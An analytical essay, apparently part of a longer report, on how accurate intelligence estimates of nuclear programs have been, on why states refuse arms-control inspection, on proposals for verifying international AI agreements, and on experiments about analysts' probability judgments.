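In 1984 the CIA realised that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, in North Korea, could produce plutonium for weapons. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), by a former CIA analyst, American intelligence was the only source on the program until 1992. It gave a good picture of the buildings but not of their purpose. When North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, CIA analysts took this as a sign of peaceful intent. In October 1986 they thought it unlikely that North Korea would put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre, or agree to open one to inspectors.

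North Korea took more than six years to let the inspectors in. When they arrived in May 1992, North Korea surprised them by saying its reprocessing plant had already separated some plutonium, though less than 100 grams. The inspectors took samples, which the United States and other countries helped analyse. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportions of the two in a sample show roughly when the plutonium was separated. North Korea had admitted to one round of separation, but the samples suggested several, so it had probably made more plutonium than it declared.

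The IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not how much more. The plant's waste might have shown the amount. American satellites had photographed what looked like camouflaged waste sites nearby, and the United States gave the pictures to the IAEA. The agency asked for a special inspection, but in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead. Inspectors had found the discrepancy and satellite photographs had shown where to look next, but neither could establish the quantity. That November, an American National Intelligence Estimate reportedly put the chance that North Korea had already made one or two weapons at better than even. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

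In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium work, with IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon to verify the freeze. American agencies then began looking for secret sites elsewhere. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a copy of Yongbyon. North Korea let Americans visit in return for 400,000 tons of food aid. After a week there in May 1999, the visitors concluded that the site held no reactor or reprocessing plant and was unsuitable for either. Froscher thinks the agency's conviction that North Korea would cheat probably contributed to the false alarm.

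North Korea was cheating by pursuing uranium enrichment. American intelligence noticed its attempts to buy centrifuge equipment, which inspectors at Yongbyon had no way to see. In October 2002 an American envoy confronted the North Koreans, and the freeze on their plutonium program collapsed within months. By the end of June 2003 they had extracted enough plutonium for four or five weapons from fuel that the IAEA had been monitoring. Froscher thinks the agreement was already failing. Even so, after the United States acted on a correct report about the uranium program, inspectors could no longer monitor the plutonium program, which was closer to producing a bomb.

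### South Africa

South Africa is the clearest example of inspectors confirming that a country had disarmed. It dismantled its six bombs in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its highly enriched uranium without saying what it had been for. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons only in March 1993. By then officials had destroyed much of the paperwork on the bombs' design, but they had kept the enrichment plant's operating records. The government let IAEA inspectors go wherever they asked. The inspectors used the plant's records to work out how much weapons-grade uranium it should have produced, compared that with the stock and found no sign that any was missing.

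Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret in 1991, and few people believed that it had. South Africa's claim was easier to prove, because inspectors can measure enriched uranium but mostly can't measure destroyed anthrax. South Africa also had much less to fear from openness, since no foreign power was trying to overthrow de Klerk, who was negotiating an end to white rule.

### Why states refuse inspection

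*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to limit their arms and inspect each other because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also help the other side to attack. Otherwise, rivals should often do better under such agreements, since arms races are expensive and inspectors are cheap.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The watching state offers concessions and withdraws them if it catches the other cheating. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state that might arm will comply if

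[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the watching state detects an unsuccessful round. *S* is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from successful cheating, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

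Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If a round of secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success, the watching state has to detect about 17 percent of the unsuccessful rounds. If the chance is 20 percent, it has to detect about 44 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

Espionage alone is sometimes enough to detect cheating. When it isn't, the watched state can admit inspectors, which raises *τ*. But inspectors may also see things that would be useful in a war, and if they see enough, the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if catching cheating requires more openness than is safe for the watched state.

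Historically, rivals have mostly agreed to limit weapons they could monitor without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They could not agree on limits for air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could easily switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count.

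Mobile missiles were harder to track. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same inspections at home. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, they settled for access to one Soviet factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

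Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors in Iraq to protect himself. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to places such as his palaces and the offices of the service that both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. In recorded meetings, his officials worried that inspections would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman reject the idea that he was bluffing to deter Iran, but he could have had both motives.

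They are less convincing when they say that war would have been avoided without this trade-off. Their evidence that a thorough enough search was possible is the Iraq Survey Group, which worked in an occupied country. Inspectors had also returned to Iraq and were finding no weapons before the United States invaded. They also assume in their model that monitoring never produces a false alarm. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results, but a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain because a state might be punished for cheating when it had complied. Iraq and Kumchang-ri suggest that false alarms are a real problem.

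Vaynman has since added domestic politics to the explanation. According to New Books Network's page on her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. That would fit South Africa under de Klerk.

### What two AI proposals leave to intelligence services

Hendrycks and colleagues call for inspection alongside espionage, and two other proposals from 2025 describe in more detail how states could divide the work.

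*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. To verify compliance, states would have to check the computing that others declare and find any that others hide. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

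The technical layers resemble the missile sensor of 1987 because they could confirm compliance without exposing a company's models or code, but they still need a lot of research. The three layers that depend on people are closest to ready, though Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on spies and informants. A state can use national intelligence without anyone's permission, but its findings are hard for third parties to check.

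Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden datacenters only as supplements, because a state could build underground or spread the work over small sites. They put more trust in the number of people who would know about the work and might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Relying on such numbers may be too hopeful, given that Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and went sixteen years without a senior defector. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state could use a small, closely watched team, and that automation may reduce the number of people needed.

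*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below what some leading models of 2025 had used. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring.

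Intelligence services would have to find whatever a state did not declare. The authors think they could easily locate datacenters with 100,000 of these chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100, a number still well above the treaty's limit of 16. They estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 in two years. The draft would ban the research that reduces these computing needs, but the authors admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

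If an intelligence service found something suspicious, the treaty allows challenge inspections, with access to the site within 24 hours. But these need the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies.

The draft would also have the treaty's technical body pass everything it learned to both governments, whose intelligence services would run their own checks. The United States took information from UNSCOM secretly, but under the draft both sides would know about the sharing and benefit from it. Even so, each would learn exactly where the other's chips were. The authors count this as an advantage, since consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, it also gives a government good reason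 to refuse to sign.

### American and Chinese contact by December 2026

Official contact between the United States and China was still far from inspection in 2026. In May the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments as saying they would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

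EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that by 12 November the two countries were developing the incident channel and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models. These arrangements depend on what each government chooses to tell the other.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have a reason to say little if they expect the Americans to use the talks that way.

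## How often estimates of nuclear programs were right

The Soviet bomb, Biopreparat, India's tests and Iraq's missing weapons are famous because American intelligence got them wrong, so they can't show how often it gets things wrong. To calculate an error rate, we would also have to know how many judgments the agencies made, including the routine ones. Four errors would be a rate of 10 percent in 40 judgments but only 1 percent in 400.

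US intelligence agencies grade how analysts reason and write, and hold post-mortems on prominent mistakes, but do not systematically check whether estimates came true (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014, *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*). Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations elsewhere don't either. Scholars have therefore had to work out how often estimates of nuclear programs were right, mostly from declassified files.

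### Who wanted the bomb, 1957 to 1966

Miller checked judgments in US National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) about whether 34 countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. He counted a judgment as right if the analysts thought something more likely than not and it happened in the period they gave, or if they thought it unlikely and it did not happen. Of the 199 judgments clear enough to test, 78 percent were right. Accuracy was 39 percent in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, and was above 80 percent in 1961 and 1963.

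His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives separate accuracy rates for predictions that a country would seek the bomb and predictions that it would not. Those percentages convert into the following counts.

| What analysts expected, and what happened | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Would seek the bomb, and did | 14 | 43 |
| Would seek the bomb, but did not (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
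| Would not seek the bomb, but did (miss) | 4 | 13 |
| Would not seek the bomb, and did not | 7 | 92 |

In 1957 and 1958, the analysts were right less often than someone who always answered "no", who would have been right in 25 of 43 cases. From 1960, the analysts were right in 135 of 156 cases, while someone who always answered "no" would have been right in 100.

Analysts caught just under four in five of the real cases in both periods, while false alarms fell from 18 of 25 innocent cases to 8 of 100. A stricter threshold alone would have reduced false alarms but increased misses. Their *d′*, a measure of skill at telling real cases from innocent ones, rose from about 0.2 to about 2.1. Some of the later innocent cases, such as Denmark and Hungary, were easy. But Miller also found that estimates improved for the same countries across the two periods, including West Germany, Japan and Canada,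 which analysts had wrongly suspected at least twice in the 1950s.

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and checks several other explanations. American reconnaissance satellites began flying in 1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China and India, not the American allies where the estimates improved. A photograph of a reactor also doesn't show what its owner intends. President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority in 1961, after accuracy had already jumped. The board that supervised the estimates hardly changed between 1958 and 1960.

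Learning seems the best explanation, though the early record consists of only 43 judgments from two years, and these were not really independent. If the drafters in 1957 believed that most countries able to build a bomb would want one, that single belief could have made them wrong about many countries.

### How much the stated confidence was worth

Miller also compared the analysts' confidence in each judgment with what happened. He converted their wording into probabilities, and the table shows the five levels they used most.

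| Probability of the event | Number of judgments | Came true, 1957–66 | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 78% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |
| 95% | 16 | 81% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 75% | 50 | 62% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 20% | 28 | 14% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 0% | 36 | 8% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |

If the estimates had been perfectly calibrated, all 45 judgments in the top row would have come true. Ten did not, and eight of those were made in 1957 and 1958. Judgments given a 75 percent probability came true 62 percent of the time over the whole decade, but almost exactly 75 percent of the time from 1960 onward.

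Part of the gap may come from translating words into numbers. Smith put "probably" at 60 or 65 percent. If most of the judgments in the 75 percent row used that word, they came true about as often as their drafters meant.

Analysts sounded equally certain in the period when six of their 14 certain judgments came true and in the period when 29 of 31 did. A policymaker in 1957 therefore could not have known whether he was in the less accurate period or the more accurate one. The only way to tell was to check old estimates against events, which takes years when the forecasts look ten years ahead.

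Another 54 judgments were too vague to test, because the analysts had written that a country "could" or "might" do something. Of all 253 judgments, only 62 percent were both testable and right. Vagueness doesn't explain the improvement, since vague judgments were slightly less common in the 1960s.

A government deciding whether to act now needs judgments that give a more specific period than the usual ten years. After Miller controlled for the type of country and other factors, such judgments were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right.

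### How far the programs had come

Alex Bollfrass, then a nuclear security fellow at Harvard, compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the Americans were the most accurate, followed by the British. Both were right well over 90 percent of the time, far more often than the two German services. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a program's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates.

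If that ratio holds for American estimates alone, fewer than one in a hundred were exaggerations. The 2002 Iraq estimate would then be a very unusual mistake, as Bollfrass says it was.

He also found that intelligence tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. He thinks that even inspectors who only check nuclear material accounts at declared sites make secret work much harder to hide. That is plausible, but countries that accept strict inspections may also have less to hide, which would make them easier to assess anyway.

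Large and complex programs were harder to judge than small ones. So were programs that relied heavily on imports, though one might expect foreign purchases to leave evidence. American and British intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan while he bought equipment for Pakistan, but they still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

Formal diplomatic commitments helped analysts, partly because a government that refused a particular restriction showed which options it wanted to keep. But such commitments can also mislead, as North Korea's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty misled the CIA.

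### Why the counts point in different directions

Miller found that early analysts raised too many false alarms, whereas Bollfrass found mostly underestimates, probably mainly because they measured different things. Miller examined whether analysts knew which countries wanted the bomb. In the 1950s, analysts overpredicted because many countries that could have built one chose not to. Bollfrass examined estimates of how far programs had come. These are likely to be too low, as with China's uranium in 1962, because analysts tend to leave out hidden work.

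The period covered also matters, because Bollfrass's ratio is for the years since the 1960s, when even the analysts in Miller's study made more misses (13) than false alarms (8).

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount also studied progress, so their findings are harder to reconcile with Bollfrass's. Their 2006 conference paper, *Misunderestimation*, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch puts the number of overestimates at nine of the 16 in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 article about Montgomery's research.

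A country-by-country count gives each program one verdict, however many estimates the agencies wrote about it. Bollfrass seems to have counted estimates, so a program that analysts assessed correctly for twenty years and then exaggerated once would look different in the two studies. Libya is one of Montgomery's nine overestimates, although the CIA closely followed its purchases from Khan in the years before it gave up its program in 2003.

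Another difficulty is that analysts often describe the worst a rival could do. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes this as a regular practice in estimates of Soviet forces, sometimes alongside the most likely case and sometimes instead of it. If analysts write that a country could have a bomb in five years and its program then stalls, a scholar who reads the estimate as a prediction will record an overestimate, though the analysts may have been right about what was possible.

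Montgomery and Mount attribute the errors mainly to policy. Montgomery's example is North Korea, where American warnings became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. But a government may also toughen its policy because the evidence has become more alarming, and the timing alone can't show which caused the other. Montgomery also doubted that North Korea had a developed uranium enrichment program, but later in 2010 the North Koreans showed a complete enrichment plant to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker. Montgomery's general point may still hold, and Iraq gives it some support, but North Korea turned out to be a poor example.

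### Canadian forecasts

The closest thing to an official record of how accurate intelligence forecasts are comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside their division recorded what happened.

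The forecasts were directionally correct 94 percent of the time. Unlike the officials in Friedman's experiments, the analysts were underconfident. When the analysts gave an event a 75 percent chance, about 90 percent would have been more accurate.

This is an impressive record, but the forecasts concerned regional politics, and few resembled a judgment about a secret weapons program. In one, analysts put the chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months at one in ten. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, pointed out that 59 percent of the forecasts covered less than six months and that the analysts answered more than half of the questions almost perfectly. The raters who sorted the forecasts by difficulty did so afterwards, when hindsight could have influenced them.

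Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, used 3,622 forecasts to test whether easy questions explained the result. They found the analysts just as skilful on the key judgments as on the rest, which makes it less likely that trivial background statements had raised the score. But 1,609 of the forecasts, or 44 percent, were too vague to score, twice the share that Miller had to set aside.

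### Averages and hard targets

A high average accuracy can hide a poor record on the countries that matter most. If analysts judge 90 fairly open countries correctly 97 percent of the time and 10 closed, hostile ones correctly 40 percent of the time, their overall score is about 91 percent. Anyone who relied on that figure to plan an attack on one of the 10 would be badly misled.

Miller's sample leans towards relatively open countries. It leaves out the Soviet Union, which already had the bomb, and about half of the judgments are about Canada, Japan and American allies in Europe. China was the only hostile country in the sample that was close to building a bomb. Analysts were right in 13 of 15 judgments about China's intentions, but they misjudged how soon it could test a bomb.

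Averages also give every error the same weight, however serious. Tetlock and Mellers write that analysts who "were only wrong once and missed World War III" should not expect public acclaim.

### Dimona

Israel was friendly to the United States, but it worked hard to hide its reactor at Dimona. The Eisenhower administration discovered the project only in the last months of 1960. By then Israel had been digging and building at the site for at least two years, and its secret nuclear agreement with France was more than three years old. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, who think discovering the project even a year earlier might have let Washington press the foreign suppliers, France and Norway, to stop.

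In Miller's data, the Americans were nonetheless right in nine of 11 judgments about Israel. Both figures can be correct, because analysts can raise their score again within a year or two of finding a program, even though the period when it was easiest to stop has passed. Israel was one of the few cases where American accuracy fell after 1958, and American officials conducted a post-mortem on the failure in January 1961.

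Other services had the same trouble for much longer. In 1961 the British thought Israel would be technically able to test a nuclear weapon in 1965. In 1965 they moved the earliest date to the end of 1966, but expected Israel's leaders to delay a test for as long as they could. By 1973 they said only that they could not ignore the possibility that Israel could produce a few weapons very quickly.

West German intelligence told the chancellor in 1974 that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970. It raised the estimate to 15 bombs in 1981, but in 1985 it still had no proof that Israel had any weapons. East German military intelligence was more confident and reported exactly 20 warheads in 1988, far fewer than Vanunu's photographs had suggested two years earlier.

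Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so scholars have to check these estimates against the best outside reconstruction of its program. If the scholars and the analysts made the same mistake, the accuracy scores would not show it.

### North Korea in 2017

At the start of 2017, American agencies told the new Trump administration that North Korea would need four years or more to develop a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. One official remembered the dates as 2020 or even 2022. According to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, a *New York Times* report, that estimate was soon out of date. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile on 4 July and again a few weeks later. In September it exploded what was probably a hydrogen bomb, which the agencies had also thought was years away. A missile it tested in November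 could fly about 8,100 miles, far enough to reach anywhere in the United States.

Intelligence officials admitted to two wrong assumptions. They had expected North Korea to take about as long to master the rockets as other countries had during the Cold War, underestimating its access to computer modelling and foreign experts. They had also misjudged how much the program mattered to Kim Jong Un, who gave it a higher priority than his father or grandfather had.

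Failed tests probably added to the confusion. Seven of the eight intermediate-range missiles that North Korea tested in 2016 failed, and some officials partly credited American sabotage. Meanwhile, Kim was apparently developing a different engine in parallel, based on an old Soviet design. When a state sabotages a rival's program, its analysts have to judge the rival's progress partly from failures their own side may have caused.

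The longer-range forecasts had been better, though a 1995 estimate understated the threat. It judged it "unlikely" that North Korea would obtain the technology for a longer-range intercontinental missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* notes that North Korea launched a three-stage rocket less than three years later. In 2000 the National Intelligence Council predicted that North Korea would most likely have a nuclear missile able to reach American cities by 2015. In early 2011 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said North Korea was within five years of being able to fire a long-range missile. If North Korea gained the capability in 2017, the 2000 forecast was about two years early and Gates's was about one year early. The estimate from the start of 2017 was at least three years late.

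The 2017 date is debatable. North Korea had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry, and Hecker thought it still needed at least two more years and several more tests. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence said it was "dead wrong" to suggest that the agencies had not seen the tests coming, and that North Korea's capabilities were within the agencies' projected windows. Bollfrass also thinks the long-range warnings deserve more weight than the failure to track progress from quarter to quarter. Over a ten-year window like the one in Miller's study, the 2017 estimate would probably count as correct, because the analysts did expect North Korea to succeed.

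For a government considering an attack, the shorter timetable was the important one, and the number of targets mattered too. At the start of 2018, most American agencies thought North Korea had 20 or 30 nuclear weapons, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it had more than 50. If the larger figure was right, a strike planned on the smaller one could have left at least 20 weapons untouched.

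## Experiments on analysts' judgment and leaders' use of it

The inquiries into the Iraq error blamed poor reasoning and overstated certainty, but nobody can rerun 2002 with better-trained analysts to see whether the estimate would change. Researchers can instead run experiments in which they give similar people the same task, change one thing for a random half and compare the answers. Serving officials and analysts have taken part in several such experiments.

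### Overconfidence and a two-minute briefing

Friedman analysed judgments from 1,894 people at four military colleges in Canada, Norway, Italy and the United States. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilian officials. Each person was given 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements that they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

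Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This is called a Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but they were so overconfident that on average they would have scored better by always answering 50 percent.

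The officials also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent at most. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 percent. An analyst asked whether Iraq is building centrifuges may therefore lean slightly towards yes from the start. Friedman advises weighing several explanations at once, such as centrifuges, rockets or something else.

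He also tested a remedy. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been, while 643 others did not. The briefed officials scored 0.274 on average, and the others 0.291. The improvement is real but modest, and the briefed officials still did worse than someone answering 50 percent every time. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from their expressing less certainty. Each official took the survey only once, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts. Longer training has also helped, including a one-hour online course for amateur forecasters and a set of six videos for intelligence analysts.

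Telling everybody to be less certain would hurt people who are already too cautious. Friedman suggests that someone who thinks an outcome is likely should put it closer to 60 percent than 90. That advice would have made the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored less accurate, because they were underconfident. The two results may differ partly because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Judging a hidden weapons program is presumably hard, so Friedman's result may be the better guide, but an agency would have to score its own analysts to know which correction they needed.

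### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and then measure another harm of vague language, the accuracy a forecast loses when someone rounds it off.

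The researchers used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US government from 2011 to 2015. The researchers moved each percentage to the middle of the range that a vaguer expression covers. For example, "we judge" means little more than that something is probably true, so a forecast of 95 percent became 75 percent.

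The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on the median question. Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of participants each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven terms in the official US scale of 2015 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven terms covering equal ranges | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Low, medium or high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| "We judge" or "we assess" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

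The results support a defined scale of words almost as well as the numbers the researchers want added to intelligence reports, because the 2015 scale loses very little accuracy. It does better than a scale with equal ranges because its terms for near-certainty cover only a few percentage points, and the best forecasters often had good reason to be nearly certain. The expressions that lost the most accuracy were the kind analysts used in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, such as "we judge" that all key parts of the germ weapons program were active. Replacing that language with defined terms is therefore one of the better-supported changes since Iraq.

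Rounding doesn't capture the kind of misunderstanding Kennedy had, so vague words probably do more harm than rounding does. But volunteers made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and fine distinctions may matter less in a ten-year estimate of a nuclear program.

Confidence levels can also be mistaken for probabilities. Officially, confidence describes how good the evidence is and probability describes how likely the claim is to be true, but analysts often mix the two. In 2008 American officials said they believed that Syria's reactor was for weapons, but with low confidence. A reader who took "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" would have concluded that the officials thought the reactor was probably not for weapons.

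### How officials react to numbers

US intelligence agencies have often avoided percentages because the numbers might look more scientific than they are. In a 2007 estimate, they explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". One worry is that percentages would make leaders too ready to act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 officials, most of them American lieutenant colonels, colonels and officers of equivalent rank.

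At the National War College, 208 officials read three invented scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Half saw the probabilities as words and half as percentages. They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

In one version of the hostage scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers in Syria. They were "likely" (65 percent) to be at a particular compound, and if they were, special forces were "very likely" (80 percent) to be able to bring them out alive. If the raid failed, ISIS would almost certainly kill them. Officials who saw the percentages supported the raid almost a full point less than those who saw the words. The researchers gave the same version to 199 officials at another college, the Air University, where average support for the raid was 4.5 with percentages and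 5.3 with words. Average support for waiting was 4.1 with percentages and 3.1 with words.

Across all three scenarios at the National War College, however, the percentages had no significant effect on support for acting. The experiment is good evidence that percentages do not make officials more eager to act, and weaker evidence that percentages make them more cautious.

The researchers don't know why numbers reduced support for the raid, but arithmetic may be part of the reason. If there is a 65 percent chance that the hostages are there and an 80 percent chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is only 52 percent. Leaders who are told "likely" and "very likely" can't multiply the words, so they may overestimate the chance of success. Analysts made a similar mistake in 2002 when they inferred from tanker trucks that Iraq was making chemical weapons. If this explanation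 is right, numbers would be especially useful when an attack depends on several uncertain judgments.

Writing in numbers can also make forecasts less accurate. The National War College officials answered another 35 questions about world affairs, with half of the officials using percentages and half using a seven-term verbal scale. Those who used percentages scored 14 percent worse, mainly because they chose extreme probabilities more often. The gap shrinks to 6 percent under a different way of converting the words into numbers, and it was not significant among the better half of the officials. Percentages preserve poor forecasters' exaggerations as well as good forecasters' knowledge, so an agency that wanted its analysts to use them would do well to train and score the analysts first.

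### Structured techniques and other remedies after Iraq

In 2004, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, Congress required American analysts to use structured techniques, set procedures meant to reduce bias. Britain made similar reforms. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed one of the best known techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

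An analyst using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. So an explanation with four strong items for it and one strong item against it loses to one with almost no support and one weak item against it. ACH also has no step for considering base rates.

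Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British analysts. Half learned ACH and used it, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man, such as his age and languages, and the percentage of each tribe that matched each fact. The correct answer, calculated with probability theory, was a 46 percent chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe.

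Analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more accurate than those who didn't. Their probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without. The ACH group was much better at judging which clues were useful, but this did not improve its answers.

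Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked at how the same analysts had worked. Nine of the 25 using ACH picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 not using it. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only three of the ACH group took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the others, and five followed ACH's rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. These analysts had just finished their training and had instructions in front of them, so an agency could hardly expect its staff to follow the rules more closely in ordinary work, even if a defender of ACH could say that the technique never had a fair trial.

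Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged all 50 analysts. This cut the error by 61 percent, from 23 points to 9, but someone who ignored all twelve clues and just repeated the tribes' population shares would have been off by only about 9.5 points. Averaging did improve the ranking of the tribes, which it could not have done with random answers, so the group knew more than its members' individual answers showed. Small groups, which an agency could easily assemble, achieved most of the reduction in error, but the ranking kept improving as the groups grew.

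The tribe task used exact percentages, which real evidence rarely provides. So in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence in words such as "likely", along with reports from informants of varying reliability. The participants judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. ACH did not make their judgments more consistent on any of several tests. Participants who used ACH also treated some evidence that favoured neither explanation as if it favoured one, much as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminum tubes.

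These tests are small or artificial, but they all count against requiring ACH as a way to make probability judgments more accurate. The participants received the full list of explanations, so the tests don't show whether ACH helps analysts think of one they have missed. Thinking of another explanation would not have settled the argument over the tubes, because the CIA had already heard that they might be for rockets and its experts lacked the rocket's dimensions. The experiments also don't test better vetting of informants, which the Curveball case plainly called for.

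### Known answers and no adversary

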